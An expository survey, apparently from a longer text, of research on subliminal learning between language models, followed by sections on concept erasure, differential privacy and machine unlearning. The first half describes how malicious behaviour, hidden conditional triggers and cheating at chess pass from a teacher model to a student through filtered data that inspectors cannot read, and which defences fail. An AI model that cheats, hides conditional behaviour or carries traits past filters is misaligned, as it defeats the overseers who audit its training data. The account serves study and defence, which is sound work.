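Alex Cloud and colleagues described this transfer of traits in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, standing instructions (a system prompt) to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on only the replies that consisted of numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with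 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports the same result when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Students also became more likely to give malicious answers when their teacher had been trained to give them. This happened even though, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

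Two controls suggest that the numbers don't refer to owls in any ordinary sense. When Cloud and colleagues put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the trait. They also tried a student with a different base model from the teacher's, and a liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, *Beyond Owls*, 2026). Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

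### Why imitation moves the rest of the model

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. If the teacher's weights change slightly and the student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on any input, the student's weights can't move against the direction in which the teacher's moved.

A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding input number and adds the results. Both copies start with weights (2, 1). The input (1, 1) represents the question about owls, and a higher output means a greater liking for owls. Training on this question raises each of the teacher's weights by 1.

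The student trains only on an unrelated input, (2, −1), for which the teacher outputs 4 and the student outputs 3. Gradient descent changes the student's weights by the learning rate times the gap between the outputs times the input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 1 × (2, −1) = (0.2, −0.1).

| Model | Weights | Output on the unrelated input | Output on the owl question |
|---|---|---|---|
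| Shared start | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Teacher | (3, 2) | 4 | 5 |
| Student after one step | (2.2, 0.9) | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Student with a different start | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| The same student after one step | (2.6, 0.2) | 5 | 2.8 |

The first student likes owls slightly more, although one of its weights moved the wrong way. If Δ is the change in the teacher's weights, x the input and η the learning rate, the student's weights change by η(Δ·x)x, and therefore

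student's change · Δ = η(Δ·x)²

The square can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on that input, as with (1, −1), where both outputs are 1. The second student started with the same liking for owls, but imitating the teacher reduced it. Most of the gap between that student and the teacher came from their different starting points, so closing it taught the student nothing about owls.

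Large networks aren't linear, but they behave almost linearly when their weights change very little, so the same argument holds for a small enough step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both point out that the argument doesn't cover the many steps that follow, when the student has left the shared starting point. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect. Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* summarises the claim as subliminal learning occurring in all neural networks that share a starting point. That claim therefore needs experiments as well as the proof. One small experiment uses networks that recognise handwritten digits and have extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student that imitates only the teacher's extra outputs still learns to recognise digits.

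### A copy that only some models can read

In the earlier cases, anyone who found the other encoding could understand it. A reader could measure the gap left by a name or decode a page of base64. The hidden city in *Connecting the Dots* was harder to find, but a person with a map could have worked it out from the distances. A list of numbers from a teacher model that prefers owls points to owls only for a model whose weights connect the two. The weights work like the key to a one-time pad, and a filter that checks the data for meaning doesn't have that key.

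Someone with access to the model can identify the trait more effectively. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset, and approximately recovers the teacher's instructions even from data that doesn't pass the trait on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait without the data, by comparing changes in the student's weights with directions that represent words in the base model.

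### Which numbers carry the trait

One early explanation was token entanglement. *It's Owl in the Numbers* argues that a model has far more tokens than dimensions to represent them, so their representations have to overlap, and making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A reader objected that random vectors in so many dimensions hardly overlap, so lack of space can't fully explain the entanglement. Later work found that traits still transferred when researchers excluded the entangled numbers. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that entanglement contributes to transfer through number lists but isn't the main cause.

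A better-supported account attributes transfer to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. The trait still transfers when a student is trained only on these positions, and transfers less when they are excluded. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under a trait prompt than under a neutral one. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in a sequence from an owl-loving teacher, and 71% in one from a malicious teacher.

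Studies disagree about whether the order of the numbers matters. Shuffling them across replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that frequencies alone can be enough for transfer in smaller models. They counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In three 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, the new lists kept 40–92% of the original transfer. In four one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, they kept only 5–36%.

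Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animal without a teacher model. They trained the models on random numbers and changed the preference just by choosing which numbers the models didn't learn to predict. The numbers that worked varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed. A fixed list of banned numbers is therefore unlikely to help.

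### What the student learns

These findings locate the signal but don't explain how it turns into a liking for owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the system prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's residual stream. They calculated this vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. As the student trained on the numbers, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction. Resetting the component along that direction to its original value removed over half of the trait-related behaviour.

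This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues added the vectors for 16 animals directly to Qwen. Four of the vectors never made the model name the animal, and the preferences for those four animals didn't transfer through numbers either.

The signal is redundant within the model too. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), student models learned to match the teacher's internal vector on only some randomly chosen dimensions. Students that matched 500 or more dimensions acquired nearly all of the teacher's liking for cats, and transfer largely disappeared only when they matched a single dimension.

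A single steering vector doesn't explain everything a student learns from filtered data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. They then removed digits and task-related words from the teacher's writing on other subjects and trained a student on the rest. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The best steering vector matched the student on inputs within the training range, but outside that range it explained 11% of the variation, compared with the student's 29%.

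That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each position. A student that received only the teacher's written text explained none of the variation. Ordinary text was enough for an easier skill, counting letters, where a student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%.

Conditional behaviour also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another test, a teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

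### When transfer fails

The effect is unreliable in many settings. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, "AI is superior to humans".

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a student shows the trait depends heavily on its system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. A tester who changes the prompt could therefore miss the trait.

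Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. The number of directions is called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights without this restriction. But they used the same learning rate for every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

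The fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly, though, when it was trained on 500,000 different lists. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective than adding new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists, whereas with more examples or fewer adjustable weights, adopting the teacher's preference is simpler. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) adds that the student has to work backwards from noisy outputs to the vector behind them, so an error that is nearly invisible in one step can dominate the final result.

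### Students with a different base model

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start with the same weights, because otherwise they don't share the structures that link a preference to a change in the numbers. The theorem shows that having the same starting weights is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

Tang and colleagues tested this with models whose training histories were known. They counted the students that ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student, and measured how much these students exceeded their own controls.

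| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

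Traits can therefore pass between different models, but the effect is usually weak. Some of the largest effects in Pythia appeared only after training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The filtered text contained no animal names, but the teacher still assigned probabilities to those names. The filter had missed this ordinary copy of the information, and the student learned from it. In one pair of Pythia models, ignoring the probabilities for the names removed almost all of the transfer.

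Leftover meaning also explains a related result, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered answers to everyday questions. Feng and colleagues write that later work found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often spot. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had suggested to Scientific American that inadequate filtering might explain the original findings. Her explanation seems right for these answers, but it doesn't fit number lists that pass a trait strongly to the same model and hardly at all to others.

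### Which defences researchers have measured

The simplest defence is to use a student with a different base model, but a developer who wants to improve a model with its own outputs can't do this. Several teams have instead changed how they train the student.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, which doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. It assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across different tasks, so it may not work for conditional behaviour such as answering in French after a woman's name. Its developers tested it on only one model.

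Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the student doesn't learn to produce it unprompted. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can depend on how precisely the prompt names the trait, which is a problem when the trait is unknown. The paper also measures how much useful ability each defence preserves, since a defence that stops the student from learning anything from its teacher would block the trait but defeat the purpose of training.

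Another idea is to penalise the student for moving away from the original model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on a penalty that compares the two models' output probabilities. But Feng and colleagues found that penalties on weight changes made transfer through number lists much stronger. A penalty on output probabilities had the same effect in a related experiment that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers therefore can't assume that staying close to the original model is safer.

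Asking the finished student for its favourite animal is also an insufficient test. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" to that question but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), preferences for similar animals, cities or colours also rose, often by more than the teacher's own preference did.

A trait that survives filtering in practice may have a cause other than subliminal learning. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines two traits of Google's Gemini models: expressing distress when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, and doubting that the year is 2026. One hypothesis it considers is that Gemini acquires such traits in pretraining, in which case they would appear even after fine-tuning on text from an entirely different model.

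## What removal can guarantee

Several erasers passed every test their developers ran but later failed against a different kind of attack. A mathematical guarantee covers every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold. The table lists four guarantees about the content of a release, from weakest to strongest.

| Promise | Assumption about the attacker | Can a useful release keep it? |
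|---|---|---|
| No linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess (linear guardedness) | Uses only linear methods | Yes |
| Nobody can infer the attribute from the release | Has no other information about the input | Yes, but it loses whatever depends on the attribute |
| The release reveals nothing beyond the answer to one task | May already know the answer | Only if the original data leaves no doubt about the answer |
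| The release doesn't help anyone learn anything about any person | None | No |

Developers can also make promises about individual records. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record on a result. Exact unlearning produces the model that training without a record would have produced, and certified unlearning produces one that is provably close to it. These promises are easier to keep, but a record's content can still survive if other records contain it too.

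### Hiding one attribute from every method

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calculates how much of a representation can be kept if no method can infer a chosen concept from what remains. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the erased version. The eraser computes Z from X, perhaps with some randomness, and has no separate access to A. Z therefore contains no information about A beyond what X already provides, so I(Z;A|X) = 0.

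There are two ways to split up the information that Z carries about X and A together:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

The second term on the left is zero, as just explained. Perfect erasure makes I(Z;A) zero as well, which leaves

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A) ≤ H(X|A)

The erased version can therefore keep at most H(X|A) bits, the uncertainty about the input that remains once the concept is known.

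Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, four from women and four from men. Identifying an input takes 3 bits, or 2 if the person's gender is already known, so an eraser that removes all information about gender can keep at most 2 bits. A simple eraser keeps 2 bits by numbering the inputs in each group from 1 to 4 and releasing only the number. Each number is equally likely to come from a woman or a man, so it reveals nothing about gender, but anyone who also learns the gender can identify the input.

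An eraser that always gives the same output for the same input can't reach the bound when the probabilities in one group aren't a rearrangement of those in the other. The paper states this for all erasers, but one that uses randomness can reach the bound in some cases. Suppose half the people are women, with four equally likely inputs, and half are men, with two. The bound is then 1.5 bits. A fixed rule has to merge the women's inputs into two pairs, which leaves 1 bit. A random rule can give each of the women's inputs its own number from 1 to 4, then choose with equal probability between 1 and 2 for one of the men's inputs and between 3 and 4 for the other. All four numbers are equally likely in both groups, and the output keeps the full 1.5 bits.

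By the same equation, every bit kept about the input beyond H(X|A) leaks at least one bit about the concept. With the eight inputs, keeping 2.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits about gender. An eraser achieves this minimum if it always releases the number and adds the gender half the time. An eraser that releases the whole input five times out of six, and a blank otherwise, also keeps 2.5 bits but leaks 0.83 bits about gender.

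If the task is to predict the erased concept, perfect erasure leaves a classifier no better than guessing, because the label Y is the same as A and I(Z;Y) = I(Z;A) = 0. If the label only partly depends on the concept, some of the information about the label is lost. In Akbari and colleagues' unbalanced tweets, for example, 80% of the happy ones were in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones in the other. After perfect erasure, a classifier has to answer "happy" equally often for both dialects. If there are equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the true shares of happy tweets in the two dialects are 80% and 20%, so the classifier's error rates in the two dialects must add up to at least 60%. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 70%, however good the original vectors were.

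The paper's own eraser maps every group onto a common distribution, as the numbering does. On artificial data with matching groups, it leaked nothing and reached the bound, which applies to every eraser. LEACE and INLP leaked information on the same data, and two nonlinear methods lost much of the content. The paper's eraser also leaked less than the other methods when it removed gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from an OpenAI model's embeddings of online comments. But it requires the probability of each vector in each group, which can only be estimated from a sample when the data is real. The evidence that a practical method can reach the bound therefore comes from artificial data.

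### Revealing nothing but the answer

A person who sends a photograph to an online service may want the service to detect only whether they are smiling. Computer security has a similar rule, the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs for its job. Stadler and colleagues defined this principle for machine learning and proved that a useful representation often can't satisfy the definition.

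The service receives a representation Z, computed from the photograph X, and uses it to predict a label Y. It will inevitably learn whatever follows from the label itself, like the hospital's readers who could guess at a chest tube from the diagnosis. The definition therefore limits only what Z adds. For any attribute S,

P(correct guess of S from Z and Y) / P(correct guess of S from Y alone) ≤ 2^γ

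where γ is the permitted leakage in bits. The theorem says that if every input could have any of the labels, the usefulness of Z can't exceed γ. Usefulness here is either the mutual information between Z and the label or the gain in accuracy at predicting it, also in bits. A representation that leaks nothing beyond the label is therefore useless for predicting it.

An example with 20 people shows how the leak arises. The photographs show only whether a person's mouth curves upwards, and the labels record whether each person said they were smiling.

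| | Labelled "smiling" | Labelled "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth curves upwards | 9 people | 1 person |
| Mouth doesn't curve upwards | 1 person | 9 people |

The phone sends one bit, the direction of the mouth. This lets the service predict the label with 90% accuracy instead of 50%, a gain of log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits.

Suppose someone knows a person's label and wants to identify that person among the 20. The label alone leaves ten candidates, so a guess is right 10% of the time. The bit narrows the ten to nine in 90% of cases and to one in the other 10%. The chance of a correct guess therefore rises to 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 20%. This doubling is a leak of 1 bit, which is more than the 0.85 bits of usefulness.

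The proof relies on a quantity named maximal leakage, the largest gain that Z can give an attacker about any attribute:

L = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x)

The sum adds up, over every possible output z, the probability of z under the input most likely to produce it. In the example, each output is certain for one kind of photograph, so the sum is 2 and L is 1 bit. Knowing the label could reduce the leakage only by ruling out some inputs. If every input can have every label, the label rules out none, and Z still leaks L bits beyond the label. Predicting the label is one of the inferences L covers, so the usefulness of Z can't be greater than L.

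The theorem also assumes that inputs, labels and attributes have finitely many values and that Z depends only on the photograph. But least privilege requires such a large trade-off because the labels are uncertain. If the photograph determined the label, the phone could work out the label and send only that, leaking nothing beyond what the label reveals.

The theorem doesn't establish which attribute leaks, and the leaked attribute may be harmless. It also doesn't rule out hiding one named attribute. Stadler and colleagues measured leakage using 13,143 photographs of faces and 12 attributes, such as "smiling" and "attractive". For every task, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the representation's usefulness for that task. When they trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one exceeded the limit instead. They found the same pattern in hospital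 records. A developer can therefore reasonably promise to hide a particular attribute, but should be wary of promising that a representation contains only what the task needs.

### What the attacker already knows

Even perfect erasure protects only against someone who has no other information about the input. In the eight-input example, suppose an attacker knows that the input is either the woman's input numbered 3 or the man's input numbered 2. The attacker can then tell the person's gender from the released number.

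In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal that would rule this out, which was that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful release can meet this goal in general. In the paper's example, a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and someone knows that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out her height from the database, even if it contains no data about her.

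The proof turns this into a general method. Suppose a survey will answer a yes-or-no question, and nobody can predict the answer better than by tossing a coin. Someone who has seen the data gives a hint by saying whether the survey's answer will match the answer to "Does Anna have diabetes?" The hint reveals nothing about Anna until the survey is published, when the two together reveal whether she has diabetes. The survey's answer is the key to a one-time pad, as in the xor examples.

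A longer secret needs a longer key. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) shows how to extract a key from a release that is only partly unpredictable. Its simpler proof requires somewhat more than 30 bits that readers couldn't have predicted to hide a 10-bit secret. Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent the attack if the release stays accurate enough to be useful, because the hint can include an error-correcting code that lets people who see slightly different noisy answers all recover the same key.

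The reader a public release is meant to inform may also be the attacker. Dwork and Naor write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids this problem because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't.

They also concede that the adversary in the proof is "arguably contrived", since real attackers seldom have a hint designed for a particular release. The proof rules out an absolute guarantee but doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Ordinary auxiliary information, such as the voter list that helped identify Governor Weld's medical records, provides better evidence of practical danger.

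### Limiting the effect of one record

Dwork proposed a weaker promise instead. A person's record should make little difference to what anyone learns. A randomised procedure K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set of results R,

P(K(D₁) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) is in R)

With ε = 0.5, adding or removing one record can make a result at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

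Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients with diabetes. One record changes the count by at most 1, so the clinic can satisfy the definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution is symmetrical, and its average error equals its scale, so with ε = 0.5 the published number is off by 2 patients on average. For other statistics, the scale is the largest change that one record can cause, divided by ε. (One line of Dwork's paper inverts this fraction.)

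Differential privacy guarantees only that Terry Gross's decision to contribute her data makes little difference to what someone can work out. That is a sensible promise to offer a volunteer, but someone could still work out facts about her, such as her height, from other people's data.

The guarantee also weakens when several records contain the same information. Changing c records can multiply the probability of a given output by up to e^(cε). Suppose the clinic accidentally stores one diabetic patient's record several times and publishes its count with the same noise. An attacker who knows the rest of the data wants to find out whether this patient is included, and initially considers both possibilities equally likely.

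| Copies of the record | ε for all copies together | Greatest change in likelihood | Correct guesses from the published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 times | 70% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 times | 86% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 times | 96% |

With ten copies, the patient's presence changes the count by 10, which is easy to detect when the noise averages 2. To limit ε to 0.5 for all ten copies together, the clinic would have to reduce ε to 0.05 for each record, which would raise the average error to 20 patients. It would also have to know the largest number of copies that any patient has, and redundant encoding tends to make that number hard to find.

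The records don't have to be copies. Machanavajjhala's 2012 lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, based partly on a 2011 paper with Daniel Kifer, presents correlations between records as a reason to design privacy definitions for particular kinds of data. Suppose a disease infects either everyone in Bob's household of ten or nobody, and a health agency publishes the household's number of cases with the same noise. The true number is 0 or 10, so an attacker can tell with 96% accuracy whether Bob is infected. The agency has still satisfied differential privacy with ε = 0.5, because leaving out Bob's record would change the count by at most 1, but the other nine records reveal whether he is infected.

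Kifer and Machanavajjhala's later framework, Pufferfish, lets a data holder specify which facts are secret and how the records might be related. It can therefore cover Bob's household, but only if the data holder knows about the correlation and includes it.

Each person can also add noise to their own data before sending it, a method called local differential privacy. Stadler and colleagues prove that this limits the leakage of every attribute at once, so it satisfies least privilege with γ = ε, where ε is measured in bits. By their theorem, when the labels are uncertain, the usefulness of the noisy data can't exceed ε either.

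### Deleting a record from a trained model

Differential privacy protects every record before anyone asks for a deletion. Unlearning starts with a request to remove particular records from a model already trained on them, and the simplest exact method is to retrain the model without them.

Developers can reduce the retraining that removal requires if they plan for it before training. One method, sharding, splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by voting. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model that used it. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers can't add sharding to an existing model trained in the ordinary way. They also avoid the term "exact unlearning", because readers may take it to mean that anything can be removed perfectly.

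Certified unlearning changes the existing weights and comes with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. One common version uses the inequality from differential privacy to compare the altered model with the retrained one. The proofs depend on assumptions about how training works. If a real system breaks those assumptions, the method may still work well, but the certificate no longer applies. Nearly all of these methods are for models that classify or predict, not for generative AI.

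A model trained with differential privacy is already close to the model that training without any one record would have produced. For a single deletion, the developer can therefore leave the weights unchanged and still satisfy the inequality. This is legitimate because the record had little influence to begin with, but the certificate concerns only that influence, not the facts the record contains.

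Exact unlearning has the same limit. Let R be the deleted record, D the remaining data and θ′ the retrained model. Training never used R, so

I(θ′; R | D) = 0

Someone who already has D learns nothing more about R from the retrained model. But if R contained a phone number that also appears in D, the model may still have learned the number from D. Another attacker may still have a copy of the old model, just as readers kept earlier versions of the Maxwell documents, and retraining doesn't change that copy.

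A model can reveal a removed fact even when none of the remaining records state it. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer removes a patient's data by retraining the model without it. The model has still learned from similar patients, so someone who enters the removed patient's address and demographic details may get a correct answer about that patient's health. Dwork's reader inferred Terry Gross's height in much the same way.

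The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, left copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse out of its training data. The model can still draw him, and the data included personal photographs in which he appears. For the copyrighted images, leaving them out is as good as exact unlearning, since the model was never trained on them. A developer could remove the photographs too, but would have to decide how far to go, because costumes, toys and other cartoon mice also include some of the character's features.

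Blocking Mickey Mouse in the generator's outputs would require a filter that can recognise him, so the complete system would still contain information about him even if the generator contained none.

### How much of a topic has to go

When the target is a whole topic, the developer also has to decide how many records to delete. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, treat the unwanted records as samples from one distribution, p₁, and the records to keep as samples from another, p₂. The edited data should follow a distribution p that satisfies

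KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly p describes data from the other distribution, and it is zero when the two are identical. The edited data must therefore be at least α away from the unwanted topic and no more than ε away from the rest. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.)

For two bell curves of the same width, the paper derives the best possible trade-off. A developer can reach α = KL(p₁‖p₂) at no cost by making the edited data match p₂. Going further means distorting the data worth keeping, and the smallest possible cost is

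ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))²

If KL(p₁‖p₂) is 2, for example, then α = 2 costs nothing, but α = 4.5 costs at least 0.5.

Fewer deletions may be enough if the developer chooses them well. Allouah and colleagues compare random deletion with selective deletion, which starts with the unwanted records that least resemble the ones to keep. When the two distributions are similar, a simplified formula gives the share of unwanted records to delete as 1 − √(1 − α) for random deletion and 1 − (1 − α)^(1/4) for selective deletion. It ignores constants and applies to values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.75, the shares are 50% and 29%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two formulas, but its summary table has them the right way round.)

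The experiments measured how much data had to be deleted to get halfway. For artificial data, halfway meant reaching half the divergence that deleting every unwanted record would achieve. For real data, it meant halving a retrained model's success at recognising the unwanted category.

| Unwanted data | Share deleted at random | Share deleted selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, similar to the rest | 65% | 18% |
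| Artificial, very different from the rest | 65% | 50% |
| Profane online comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% |

Profane comments, defined as those containing any of five common swear words, made up 8.6% of the training data. A model trained to detect toxic comments recognised about 88% of them, and this hardly changed until the researchers had deleted about 80% of the profane comments. The early deletions presumably had little effect because the remaining comments taught the model much the same thing as the deleted ones.

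Selective deletion takes less effort to weaken a topic's influence, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. If a developer deletes half the cat photographs, the half that look most like the pictures the developer wants to keep are still in the training data. The paper proves that a retrained model's loss on the unwanted data rises by at least α minus a correction for changes in the inputs. But the correction can be as large as α, so the guaranteed increase can be zero.

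Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, use a definition that is easier to interpret. It sets how well the best statistical test must be able to tell the edited data from the unwanted data, and how well it may tell the edited data from the data to keep. Each limit is expressed as the distance between two standard bell curves that are equally hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer chooses 3 standard deviations for the unwanted data and 0.2 for the data to keep. Given one record that is equally likely to come from the edited data or the data it is compared with, the best test must then be right at least 93% of the time for the unwanted data and at most 54% of the time for the data to keep.

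Pandey and Kulkarni also prove that neither random nor selective deletion achieves the best mathematically possible trade-off. There may therefore be better ways to choose what to delete, but their analysis covers simple families of distributions, which real text and images don't follow.

### How to state a removal claim

The statement "we removed the patient's data" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the target content, the carriers that somebody searched, the adversary class, the attacker's auxiliary information and the loss that the developer accepts. The chest-tube experiment by He and colleagues supplies most of the details for an example:

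| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether an X-ray shows a chest tube, beyond what the diagnosis suggests |
| Carriers searched | The 768 numbers in each embedding, but not the image or the doctor's notes |
| Adversary class | Linear classifiers |
| Auxiliary information | The patient's diagnosis |
| Accepted loss | The AUROC for detecting pneumothorax with a linear classifier falls from 0.907 to 0.865 |

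The hospital should also report how well the attacks worked. On new patients, linear attackers who used the diagnosis still did better than chance, so even in this narrow claim the hospital can only call the information "harder to find", not "removed". Neural networks did better than the linear attackers.

Exact unlearning supports a claim that holds against a much wider range of attackers. A developer who retrains without a record can claim that no method will find any influence of that record in the new model, even if the attacker has all the remaining training data. But this claim covers only the record's influence. To make a claim about a phone number in the record, the developer would also have to search the remaining data for that number.
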